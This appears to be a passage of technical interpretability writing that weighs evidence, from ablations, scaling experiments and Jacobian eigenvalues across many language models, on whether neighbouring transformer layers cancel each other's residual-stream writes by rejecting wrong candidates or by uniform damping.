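Neighbouring layers in Phi-3-mini write slightly against each other once the shared component is removed, although Patrawala and colleagues listed the Phi family as an exception. Removing each layer's average write alone moves Phi-3-mini from +0.083 to −0.047, while zeroing only the five outlier dimensions leaves it at +0.020. So dropout is probably not what keeps Phi's layers from opposing each other. GPT-2 stays positive under every control.

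In Gemma-2B, a single dimension hides most of the effect. Zeroing it moves the raw cosine from −0.015 to −0.121.

Mistral-7B is weaker evidence of cancellation than Patrawala and colleagues suggest when they count the Mistral family among the five that cancel. Its average is close to zero on both measures, and over all pairs its layers reinforce each other slightly.

ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further with ReLU as the gate activation, changes in the opposite direction to Phi-3-mini. Its raw cosine of −0.218 is close to the strongest in the table, but subtracting the average writes makes it positive. Dam and Gopalakrishnan attribute the raw cancellation to attention, which writes against a component that all tokens share. Because that component is present whatever the text, this is a clear case of cancellation without selection by context.

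The controlled cosine is more relevant to propose-and-reject than the raw cosine. A candidate that fits some contexts and not others has to vary from token to token, and the controlled cosine compares the parts of the writes that vary. The raw cosine measures whether the complete writes oppose each other in the running model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two cosines are almost the same.

### Transformers that do not cancel

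In a mixture of experts, each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Patrawala and colleagues left open whether neighbouring layers cancel in such models, and they do not in the two that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured. The controlled cosine is +0.031 in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts at a time, and +0.187 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32. In gpt-oss-20b, all 23 pairs of neighbouring layers reinforce each other. Both models differ from the others in more than their experts, so these results don't show that the experts are the reason for the lack of cancellation.

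Vision transformers, which process image patches instead of tokens, also seem to behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work that found positive cosines between layer writes in these models. So a transformer can work without neighbouring layers cancelling each other's writes. Whatever the cancellation does in Llama or OLMo, other models either don't need it or do it another way.

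### Writing against the whole stream

A layer may also write against layers that come before its immediate neighbour, which comparing only neighbours would miss. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared each layer's write with the entire stream it reads, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

The cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Around the middle it abruptly turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that a layer is erasing features, and positive values as a sign that it is strengthening them. At about the same depth, the writes also became much smaller relative to the stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers.

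The two kinds of measurement are related. Since the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes, a layer's cosine with the stream is a weighted sum of its cosines with each of those parts:

```
cos(cₗ, xₗ) = Σⱼ (‖cⱼ‖ / ‖xₗ‖) cos(cₗ, cⱼ)
```

Here cⱼ runs over the earlier writes and the embedding. If the previous write were a fifth as long as the stream and had a cosine of −0.2 with the current write, it would contribute −0.04 to the current write's cosine with the stream. For that cosine to be strongly negative, the current write would also have to point against older content.

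The results roughly agree that opposition occurs in the earlier part of the network, but not at its very start. But they come from different models and texts, and ten maths problems are a small sample. Csordás and colleagues also caution that features in superposition may not fit the erasing-and-strengthening interpretation, and that the cosine misses new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones.

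Like the cosine between neighbours, the cosine with the whole stream can't separate uniform shrinking from the deletion of a single feature.

### Opposite writes without a response

The cosine doesn't show which features the next layer removes, or even whether that layer responds to the previous layer's write. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature that layers 10 and 11 both read. In response, layer 10 adds a vector v and layer 11 adds −v. The cosine between these two writes is −1, but layer 11 would have written −v even if layer 10 had written nothing.

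Patrawala and colleagues recognise that a common cause of this kind could explain the correlations. Averages over tokens, positions or checkpoints can't exclude it, because they were all measured with the model running normally. An experimenter has to change what one layer writes, and leave the rest of the stream as it was, to find out whether the next layer reacts to that write.

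## What happens when the earlier write is scaled or removed?

When an experimenter enlarges one layer's write, the next layer writes more strongly against it, and when the write is removed, the opposition disappears. So the next layer is responding to the write itself, not only to something earlier in the network that affects both layers. But this experiment can't show whether the next layer removes wrong candidates or shrinks everything it reads, because either would produce the same result. Later layers can also change their output after an ablation for reasons unrelated to correction.

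### What an ablation can test

In the two-dimensional example of "bank", one layer wrote (4, 3) and the next wrote (0, −2), which reduced the financial sense by two units. Ablating the upstream layer removes (4, 3) before the next layer reads the stream. If the next layer now writes nothing, it was responding to the earlier write, but if it still writes (0, −2), it wasn't.

Ablating the next layer leaves (4, 3) in the stream uncorrected, so the experimenter can check whether the model's prediction gets worse. But the next layer may also add new content, which the ablation removes too, so a worse prediction would not prove that the subtraction was useful. Deleting only the part of the next layer's write that lies along the earlier layer's write is more precise.

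Neither ablation identifies the feature that caused the response. The experimenter has to remove one direction at a time to find it. If removing (0, 3) stops the subtraction and removing (4, 0) has no effect, the next layer was responding to the financial sense.

The result also depends on what replaces the write. Zero ablation removes the write entirely, so the next layer loses both the part specific to this token and the part that the earlier layer writes at every token. Mean ablation substitutes the earlier layer's average write, which removes only the token-specific part. Any candidates for this context would have to be in that part. Resample ablation substitutes the write from another text, which keeps the stream closer to states that occur naturally. However, the next layer may also respond to the substitute, so the experimenter has to average over several substitutes.

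Zero, mean and resample ablation can all change the length of the residual stream, and the normalisation step then rescales everything else in it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the change in length when they ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160m, using the 2% of tokens on which the head added most to the score of the correct next token. Zero ablation shortened the final stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

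### Scaling the previous write

Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the previous write, v, in the next layer's input. They added αv to the stream, so the next layer read (1 + α)v instead of v. They varied α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At −1 the write is removed, at 0 the model runs normally, and at 1 the write is doubled. At each value of α, they measured the cosine between v and what the next layer wrote.

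The cosine became more negative as α rose and less negative as it fell. The relationship was almost linear, though the correction began to level off beyond about three times the normal strength. The researchers plotted five randomly chosen cases for each of a range of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the same pattern wherever neighbouring layers cancel. Because they changed only the earlier write, a common cause further back in the network can't explain the change in the next layer's output.

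When the previous write was removed (α = −1), the cosine became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers. The next layer wrote in the direction the missing write would have had. Patrawala and colleagues call this compensation and compare it to self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. They caution that extreme values of α put the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the cancellation.

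They then ask how the next layer could pick out the previous write when it reads only the sum of everything written so far. Under propose-and-reject it doesn't need to, because it targets wrong features rather than the whole write. But a layer that damps whatever it reads doesn't need to either.

### Why the line is the same under every hypothesis

Let p be the projection of the next layer's write on v, divided by the length of v, and let p₀ be its value when v is absent. Suppose first that the layer subtracts a fixed fraction k of everything it reads. Then suppose instead that it removes only the wrong features, completely, and that these make up a share w of the squared length of v. With features at right angles to each other, the two cases give:

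```
Uniform attenuation:   p(α) = p₀ − (1 + α) k
Selective removal:     p(α) = p₀ − (1 + α) w
```

The two lines are identical when k equals w, just as the five-feature example gave the same cosine in every case. The slope under untargeted damping is the average of the different fractions, each weighted by the squared strength of its feature.

A gated neuron can still remove a candidate feature in proportion to the feature's strength, even though its gate makes the removal depend on context. This happens when the context sets the gate and the feature mainly affects the neuron's linear input, u·z.

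The line would stay straight even if the next layer compared candidates with each other. Suppose the layer removed "hundred" whenever "million" was stronger. Multiplying the whole write by 1.5 strengthens both by the same factor, so "million" stays ahead and the layer still removes "hundred". To test whether the comparison matters, an experimenter would have to strengthen one candidate without the other.

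A straight line counts against some other mechanisms. If the next layer subtracted a fixed amount once it detected a wrong candidate, the amount subtracted would stay flat as α increased and then jump. But the measured cosine is only a rough substitute for p, because it divides by the length of the next layer's write, which also changes with α.

### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan derive co-writing and damping, together with a third term for attention, from the next layer's write, cⱼ = aⱼ + mⱼ(x′), where x′ is the MLP's actual input. They run the MLP a second time on x′ − v, the same input without the earlier write. Adding and subtracting this second output changes nothing:

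```
cⱼ = aⱼ + mⱼ(x′ − v) − [mⱼ(x′ − v) − mⱼ(x′)]
```

They then project each part on v̂, the unit vector along v, and divide by the length of v:

```
A = v̂ · aⱼ / ‖v‖                          attention
C = v̂ · mⱼ(x′ − v) / ‖v‖                  co-writing
D = v̂ · [mⱼ(x′ − v) − mⱼ(x′)] / ‖v‖       damping

v̂ · cⱼ / ‖v‖ = A + C − D
```

The identity holds for any network, trained or not, so evidence for either side has to come from the sizes of its terms. When D is larger than A + C, the next layer writes against v.

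For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the window of layers where most of the cancellation occurs, the result is:

```
−0.007 + 0.148 − 0.276 = −0.135
```

Attention adds or subtracts almost nothing along the previous write. The MLP would add 14.8% of the write's length in that direction if the write were removed from its input. The write's presence lowers this by 27.6 percentage points, so the MLP subtracts 12.8% instead. The base model gives almost the same values (−0.8% for attention, 14.6% for the MLP without the write, and a reduction of 27.6 points), so instruction tuning is not the cause.

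In GPT-2, the same calculation has the opposite outcome:

```
0.140 + 0.179 − 0.141 = +0.178
```

The MLP in GPT-2 also damps the previous write, but about half as strongly as in Llama. Attention and co-writing outweigh the damping, so the layers reinforce each other. The cosine can therefore be positive even when the next layer's MLP damps the previous write. The MLP in Phi-3-mini damps by 0.148, about as much as in GPT-2, but neighbouring layers slightly oppose each other because attention and co-writing together add only 0.100.

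| Model | Attention A | Co-writing C | Damping D | A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Pythia-160m | +0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.037 | 0.180 | 0.318 | −0.175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.087 | 0.215 | 0.273 | −0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
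| Phi-3-mini | +0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| GPT-2 | +0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | +0.076 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | +0.011 | 0.071 | −0.006 | +0.089 |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 | +0.251 |

(Because of rounding, some rows are off by 0.001.)

Co-writing is positive in every row, which probably explains the positive cosine that Patrawala and colleagues found at α = −1. If the response in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were exactly linear, the projection would be +0.141 with the write removed, zero with the write at about half strength, and −0.411 with the write doubled.

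Across all sixteen models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured, damping varies about twice as much as the other two terms combined, so differences in damping account for most of the differences in cancellation between models. But among the ten gated models, co-writing tends to be higher where damping is higher (r = 0.81), so cancellation in those models depends on the balance between the two. The decomposition can't explain why GPT-2 writes so much along the previous write.

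Damping, like the slope of the scaling line, is an average over all the features in v, so its size alone doesn't show which features the layer removes.

### What grows during training

The three terms also help explain how the cancellation develops. In principle, a layer could learn to oppose its predecessor without responding to it, by predicting the predecessor's write from older content and writing the negative. Co-writing would then fall below zero during training.

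Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no such fall. They measured 15 checkpoints of OLMo-1B, from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens. Co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175, and attention stayed within 0.031 of zero. Damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304. It overtook co-writing between 64 and 129 billion tokens, when damping went from 0.122 to 0.156 and co-writing from 0.126 to 0.122. The sum of the three terms turned negative in the same interval. (The average cosine had turned negative slightly earlier. The two measures have the same sign at each token, but they weight tokens differently in the average.)

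Pythia-160m developed similarly, with damping rising from 0.023 to 0.361 while co-writing stayed between 0.115 and 0.160. In OLMoE-1B-7B, damping rose from −0.033 to 0.118 but remained below co-writing, which was around 0.2.

These models learned to respond to the previous write rather than to write a fixed opposite of it. But selective removal could produce the same curve if layers gradually learned which candidates to reject.

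### Older writes

Patrawala and colleagues report that, on average, only the layer directly after a write opposes it, and they take this as evidence for propose-and-reject. To check whether later layers stop responding, Dam and Gopalakrishnan looked at the second and third layers after the same write.

The MLP two layers later damped a write almost as strongly as the MLP directly after it. In the ten gated models, its damping per unit of the write was 90% to 95% as strong as the nearer MLP's.

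The cancellation nevertheless weakens because the rest of the stream has changed. In most of these models, the layer in between has already subtracted part of the write. The later MLP damps that subtraction as well as the write, so it partly restores what was subtracted. Attention also writes 0.010 to 0.091 more along the older write than it did one layer earlier. No single change accounts for most of the shift in every model. Three layers after the write, the average cosine is between −0.047 and +0.037.

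So the fact that cancellation is concentrated in neighbouring layers is not good evidence for a special rejection step. An MLP that damps whatever it reads would respond to old and new writes alike, and these MLPs nearly do. Selection is still possible, but it would involve several consecutive layers each removing wrong features, rather than just a proposing layer and the next one.

### Does the result depend on how the write is removed?

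Dam and Gopalakrishnan's main measurement is close to a mean ablation. They apply the same controls to v as in the controlled cosine before removing it, so the shared component and the outlier dimensions stay in the stream. This makes a large difference in gpt-oss-20b, where damping is −0.013 for the token-specific part but 0.113 for the raw write. The damping therefore seems to act mainly on the shared component or the outlier dimensions. Later layers rejecting candidates that fit only some contexts would not produce this pattern.

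Removing a whole write is a large change, and the MLP might respond differently to a smaller one, so the researchers also scaled v to half and to one and a half times its strength. The MLP's output along v departed from a straight line by a median of 13% of the damping, and by at most 22% in any model. Removing v opened or closed only 9% to 13% of the gates, and these carried 3.4% to 6.0% of the activation. The response may be close to linear because so few neurons changed state.

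They also removed the write from the whole layer's input, so that attention had to work without it too. The MLP's damping was then 0.91 to 1.05 times its original value. The change in the attention term shows how much attention itself responds to the write. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that term moves from −0.007 to +0.006, so attention's own subtraction is a minor part of the layer's total response along the write, about 5%. In Gemma-2B, the term moves from −0.087 to +0.010, and attention's share is substantial, at about 28%.

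Finally, they checked how much of the damping comes from normalisation, which rescales the rest of the stream when v is removed. They removed only the part of v at right angles to the stream, which to a first approximation avoids this rescaling. Damping in the gated models fell to 81–99% of its original value, and co-writing fell by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Up to a fifth of the measured damping may therefore come from rescaling.

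The choice of text matters little here too. On WikiText articles, damping changed by at most 0.013 in any of the sixteen models.

### Compensation after an ablation

After an ablation, the next layer writes more along v. It may be compensating for the loss of something the model needs, or it may have stopped subtracting something that is no longer there.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP block at the last token with that block's output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives to reduce noise. Then they measured how the score of the model's most likely answer changed.

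They compared the block's direct and total effects on that score. The direct effect is how much the block's own output adds to the score when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the rest of the network can change in response to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

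In one example, the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, and the attention block in layer 20 then added much more to the likely answer's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Most other attention blocks hardly changed. Later MLPs had been lowering the likely answer's score, and they lowered it less once the attention output that promoted it was gone.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. After ablations of the attention block in layer 23, the size of the original direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs subtracting less, so the apparent repair at that depth is mostly reduced damping.

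McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple rules. Under erasure, a later component always subtracts what the earlier one wrote. Under self-repair, it writes nothing as long as the earlier write is there and supplies a replacement when it is missing. Both can be put in terms of co-writing and damping, for an earlier write of length 1:

| | Written with the earlier write present | Written with it removed | Co-writing C | Damping D |
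|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next MLP in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.128 | +0.148 | 0.148 | 0.276 |

Under both rules, the later component writes one unit more after the ablation, so damping is 1. The rules differ only in co-writing, and the MLP in Llama falls between them. On average, a little under half of its response to the removal comes from no longer subtracting, and the rest comes from writing in the direction of the missing write.

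Even this second part could occur without a backup mechanism that responds to the loss of v. The MLP may always add 0.148 along v in response to other content in the stream, with damping masking the addition when v is present. A backup that switched on only when v was missing would bend the scaling line, and the measurements at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal strength show only moderate curvature. But a backup that grew gradually as v shrank would produce a straight line, as would ordinary co-writing and damping, so no scaling experiment could distinguish between them.

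Damping can also add up over several layers. Suppose an ablation removes one unit of a feature and each of the next four layers damps a quarter of whatever it reads. The gap from the normal run shrinks to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and then 0.32 units, so the four layers repair 68% of the loss without any of them detecting it. This is close to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues report, but they measured the score of a single word, and the match may be a coincidence. Such damping also couldn't explain why one particular attention block compensates while the others hardly change.

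### Repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair for single attention heads rather than whole blocks, and on general text rather than factual prompts. For Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens from the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how the score of the correct next token changed. Self-repair is the difference between that change and the change in the head's direct effect. If the replacement removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

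Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so the correct token scored higher after ablating the head than before.

Some of the repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-160m. Because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, no later block reads what these heads write, and only the final normalisation is left to respond. If S is the factor by which normalisation divides the stream before the ablation, and S′ the factor after it, the score changes by:

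```
Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect
```

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a score of 10, and ablating it shortens the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation offsets the other 0.19 by scaling up everything that remains.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, though they call this a rough indication. The direct effect is often so small that dividing by it produces extreme values, so they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They note that the figure could partly mean that normalisation more than repairs the loss in about 30% of cases. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated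 it as a share of the direct effect.

Normalisation multiplies the whole stream by one factor, so this kind of repair is not selective. It would raise a wrong answer's score as readily as a right answer's.

If an early component adds x to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early one lowers the score by only 0.3x, because the subtraction disappears too. Rushing and Nanda call this missing subtraction anti-erasure, and they also traced it in MLPs to individual neurons. For one head in Pythia-160m, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually lowered the correct token's score in the normal run, and lowered it less after the head was ablated. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small can cause self-repair in the same way.

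A few neurons in the layer often did much of the repair, but they were not always the same ones. In the cases with the most repair, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. This variation could reflect selection by context, but it would also occur if each neuron damped one fixed direction, because different texts put different features into the stream.

### Measuring one feature at a time

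To separate the hypotheses, an ablation has to remove single features from the earlier write and record what the next layer then writes along each of them. For a feature f, the identity gives attention, co-writing and damping terms of its own, in units of the strength with which the earlier layer wrote f. The feature's survival, the share of that strength that remains after the next layer, is then:

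```
survival of f = 1 + A_f + C_f − D_f
```

The important comparison is again between contexts where f is right and contexts where it is wrong, with right and wrong judged independently of the next layer. If D_f is higher where f is wrong, the layer subtracts selectively. If D_f is the same in both but A_f or C_f is higher where f is right, the layer is selective only in what it adds.

The experimenter must measure the next layer's own write, not the model's final prediction, because later layers may offset the ablation's effect before it reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later components compensate for missing features in the same way as they do for lost scores. The experimenter should also keep the normalisation factor fixed, so that removing one feature doesn't enlarge the others, and total the removed and remaining amounts over many tokens before dividing.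 Otherwise, tokens at which the earlier layer barely wrote f would produce extreme ratios like those Rushing and Nanda had to cap.

Removing features one at a time would also show whether candidates compete. At "202" in "1,808,202", the next layer may suppress "hundred" because "million" fits better. If so, removing "million" from the layer's input should leave more of "hundred" in place. Removing "million" should make no difference if the layer damps "hundred" only in proportion to its strength, or if it suppresses "hundred" because of the preceding digits and commas alone. To tell these last two apart, the experimenter would have to vary the context as well as the competing candidate.

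## Does the next layer correct only some directions?

Researchers can check whether the next layer treats all parts of the previous write alike without a dictionary of features. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer Jacobian and concluded that the next layer reverses some directions completely and strengthens others, which is their main evidence for selective correction. Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the calculation with writes from other tokens and found a similar pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the next layer picks out what the previous one wrote, though it doesn't rule out selection among the features of that write either.

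### From a layer to fifty eigenvalues

The calculation covers one token and one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. Let a be the earlier layer's write and b the next layer's. The steps are:

1. Linearise the next layer. If its input changes by a small vector Δ, the layer writes approximately b + JΔ, where J is its Jacobian. In Llama 3.1 8B, J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It includes both attention and the MLP, with the streams of all earlier tokens held fixed.
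2. Symmetrise the matrix by averaging it with its transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal), which gives J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ).
3. Find the eigenvectors vᵢ of J̄ and their eigenvalues λᵢ. Because J̄ is symmetric, its eigenvectors can serve as a new set of perpendicular axes for the stream.
4. Project the earlier write on each axis, which gives qᵢ = vᵢ · a.
5. Keep the fifty axes with the largest qᵢ² and plot a histogram of their eigenvalues.

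Patrawala and colleagues did this for 50 cases where neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B opposed each other (cosine between −0.3 and −0.1) and 50 where the cosine was within 0.015 of zero. In the opposing cases, the distribution of eigenvalues had two peaks, a taller one near −1 and a shorter one near +0.5. In the other cases, it had one strong peak at 0. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of J̄ were negative.

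An eigenvalue of −1 means a full reversal. From this, Patrawala and colleagues infer that the next layer reverses undesired features entirely instead of weakening them, and that it reinforces other features or leaves them alone. But an eigenvector need not be a feature, and the calculation doesn't identify any eigenvector as undesired.

### What the proof covers

In an appendix, Patrawala and colleagues prove that the symmetrised matrix is enough to decide whether the layer corrects a change. By "corrects" they mean that the layer's response has a negative cosine with the change. For a small Δ, the sign of that cosine is the sign of:

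```
Δ · JΔ  =  Δ · J̄Δ  =  Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · Δ)²
```

The first two expressions are equal because J and its transpose give the same number when multiplied by Δ on both sides. The layer opposes a change that lies mostly along axes with negative eigenvalues. The sum gives the size of the response along Δ, but it leaves out what the layer writes at right angles to Δ, including any new features it adds in response.

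That omission matters because an eigenvector of J̄ need not be an eigenvector of J. As an example, take two features, "million" and "second comma", and suppose that the next layer damps both by a quarter. For every unit of "second comma" it also writes 1.5 units of "million", since a second comma means that the number is in the millions. With "million" as the first dimension, the two matrices are:

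```
J  =  | −0.25   1.50 |        J̄  =  | −0.25   0.75 |
      |  0     −0.25 |              |  0.75  −0.25 |
```

The eigenvalues of J̄ are −0.25 − 0.75 = −1 and −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5, the same values as the two peaks. (The 1.5 is not a measurement. It is the value that reproduces the peaks.)

If the earlier layer writes one unit of "second comma", the next layer leaves that feature at 75% of its strength and adds "million" in response to it. The next layer damps both features equally and doesn't reject either. But half of the squared length of the write lies along each eigenvector, so the histogram would suggest that the next layer erases one half of the write and strengthens the other.

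An eigenvalue can even give the wrong result along its own axis. The earlier write has a component of −0.71 along the axis with eigenvalue −1, so that component should drop to zero. Instead it ends at +0.53, because the layer's response to the rest of the write also lies partly along this axis. These cross-effects cancel in the total, so the correct response along the whole write is still the average of the eigenvalues −1 and +0.5, which is −0.25. The symmetrised matrix can therefore give the right total but assign it to the wrong directions.

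The Jacobians of real models are far from symmetric. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the eigenvalues of average layer Jacobians in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane that the layer rotates while stretching or compressing it. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so step 2 removes this rotation. The 98% is unremarkable, since a random matrix of that size would have about 99%, but it means we can't assume that the layer only scales the axes of J̄ up or down.

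Connections between different features can't explain why the average eigenvalue in Llama is clearly negative. A connection like the one in the example raises one eigenvalue and lowers another by the same amount, so the average stays at −0.25. The negative average in Llama therefore means that the layer does shrink its input on average. The spread around that average is harder to interpret because it reflects both unequal damping and the writing of new content.

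### Fifty axes out of 4,096

The fifty axes are only 1.2% of all axes but hold at least 15% of the earlier write's variance. Even in a random vector, the fifty largest of 4,096 components hold about 10%, so the write is less concentrated than it would seem from the 1.2% alone. Dam and Gopalakrishnan made the same measurement for the Jacobian of the MLP alone in ten gated models. The top fifty axes held 12% to 33% of the previous write and 10% to 30% of a random direction, with the higher figures in the narrower models.

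The histogram may leave out up to 85% of the write, and it counts each of the fifty axes once, no matter how much of the write lies along it. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan included all the axes and weighted them by their share of the write, the response in the opposing cases was −0.339. In those cases, the layer removes about a third of a small change along the whole write, even though many of the fifty eigenvalues are near −1.

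A Jacobian is also exact only for very small changes. Patrawala and colleagues checked the approximation in 46 of the opposing cases by adding or subtracting part of the previous write. For changes of up to a tenth of the write, the error was consistently about 5% of the layer's response. Erasing a feature completely is a much larger change. The scaling experiments suggest that the response along the write as a whole stays roughly linear even for changes that large, but they didn't test individual eigenvectors.

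### Another token's write

If the two peaks came from the next layer rejecting the candidates in the previous write, a write with no candidates for this token might not produce them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore repeated the test with the text and selection rule from the released code. They used the same Jacobians, but also projected a random direction and the earlier layer's write at a different token of the text onto the axes.

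The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The percentages refer to each vector's own top fifty axes. The response is how much the layer writes along the vector per unit of change, over all axes, so −0.339 means the layer removes 33.9% of a small change.

| Cosine between the two layers' writes | Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
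| −0.3 to −0.1 | Previous write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| | Another token's write | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| | Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |
| Within 0.015 of zero | Previous write | 18% | 28% | −0.125 |
| | Another token's write | 12% | 22% | −0.131 |
| | Random direction | 3% | 11% | −0.131 |
| Any | Previous write | 32% | 30% | −0.275 |
| | Another token's write | 31% | 18% | −0.287 |
| | Random direction | 13% | 9% | −0.245 |

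In the opposing cases, another token's write has a few more strongly negative eigenvalues than the previous write does, along with a sizeable group of positive ones. A random direction has fewer of both, but the layer still responds to it 90% as strongly as to the previous write. The layer would therefore apply most of the contraction to an arbitrary vector. The MLP accounts for most of this too (−0.303 of the −0.339).

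The results were similar in the eleven gated models tested on this text. In the opposing cases, the layer contracted the previous write 1% to 44% more than it contracted a random direction. It contracted the previous write between 21% less and 6% more than it contracted another token's write.

The layer contracted the previous write more than another token's write in only three of the eleven models, and that result seems to come from selecting cases by their cosine, which favours Jacobians that shrink the previous write. When cases were not selected by cosine, the layer contracted another token's write more than the previous write in all eleven models.

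The two groups of cases that Patrawala and colleagues compared differ in how much the layer contracts any vector. Where the cosine is near zero, the response to a random direction is also much weaker, at −0.131, compared with −0.306 in the other group. The share of the previous write's top axes with eigenvalues above +0.25 is almost the same in both groups, 29% and 28%. So the layer still has strongly positive and strongly negative axes where the cosine is near zero, but fewer of the negative ones.

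The previous write and another token's write differ clearly in one way. In the opposing cases, 29% of the previous write's top eigenvalues are above +0.25, against 16% for another token's write. The previous write's share is higher in all eleven models, although the gap is only two percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Dam and Gopalakrishnan conclude that the two-peak pattern is typical of the layer's writes at any token. That conclusion fits the negative peak well, but the positive peak is partly specific to the token. The next layer may be reinforcing features that suit the context, or it may be amplifying whatever is already in the token's stream, right or wrong.

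### How strongly the MLP damps each vector

Since the MLP does most of the damping, Dam and Gopalakrishnan also measured it on its own, at every token of their sixteen documents rather than at selected places. They made a small change to the MLP's input along one direction at a time and measured how strongly the MLP's output opposed that change. They used the controlled version of each write, which excludes the outlier dimensions and the component shared by all tokens. The last column of the table compares each vector with a random direction in the same model.

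| Vector | Damping in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Relative to a random direction, ten gated models |
|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's write at this token | 0.263 | 0.96 to 1.20 |
| Previous layer's write at another token of the document | 0.289 | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| Previous layer's write in another document | 0.296 | 1.05 to 1.26 |
| Same layer's attention write at this token | 0.267 | 0.98 to 1.43 |
| Previous write with its coordinates shuffled | 0.255 | about 1 |
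| Random direction | 0.255 | 1 |

In all ten models, the MLP damped the previous layer's write at the same token less than that layer's write at a different token. The ratio was 0.88 to 0.99 when the other token came from the same document and 0.83 to 0.96 when it came from another document. In eight of the models, the MLP damped the token's own write less than that of another token in the same document in all sixteen documents.

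Comparing a write with a random direction is a weaker test than comparing it with a write from another token, which comes from the same layer and probably occupies many of the same directions. A layer's writes cluster in a few hundred directions of the residual stream, and the next MLP may be more sensitive to those than to others. This would explain why the MLP damps real writes a little more than random vectors, and why shuffling a write's coordinates removes the difference.

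The result also depends on whether the shared component and outlier dimensions are included. With both included, the MLP damps the previous write 8% to 20% more than a random direction in nine of the ten models, and 7% to 8% less in Gemma-2B. Under the same condition, the MLP in gpt-oss-20b, which is not one of the ten, damps the previous write twice as strongly as a random direction, the largest ratio in any of these comparisons. But the damping in that model seems to act mainly on the shared component or the outliers.

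### How much damping varies between directions

Damping varies widely between axes, which these averages don't show. Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculated the MLP's symmetrised Jacobian at four layers of each gated model, using one token from every document. At the 5th percentile of damping, the MLP amplified an axis by 33% to 47%, depending on the model. At the 95th, it damped an axis by 77% to 131%, and damping a component by more than 100% reverses its sign. Both sides of the debate therefore find a wide spread of eigenvalues.

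This spread applies to eigenvectors, not to directions in general. A random direction is a mixture of thousands of axes, so its damping is always close to the average. If the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which would roughly fit these percentiles, the damping of random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream has a standard deviation of only:

```
0.4 × √(2/4096)  ≈  0.009
```

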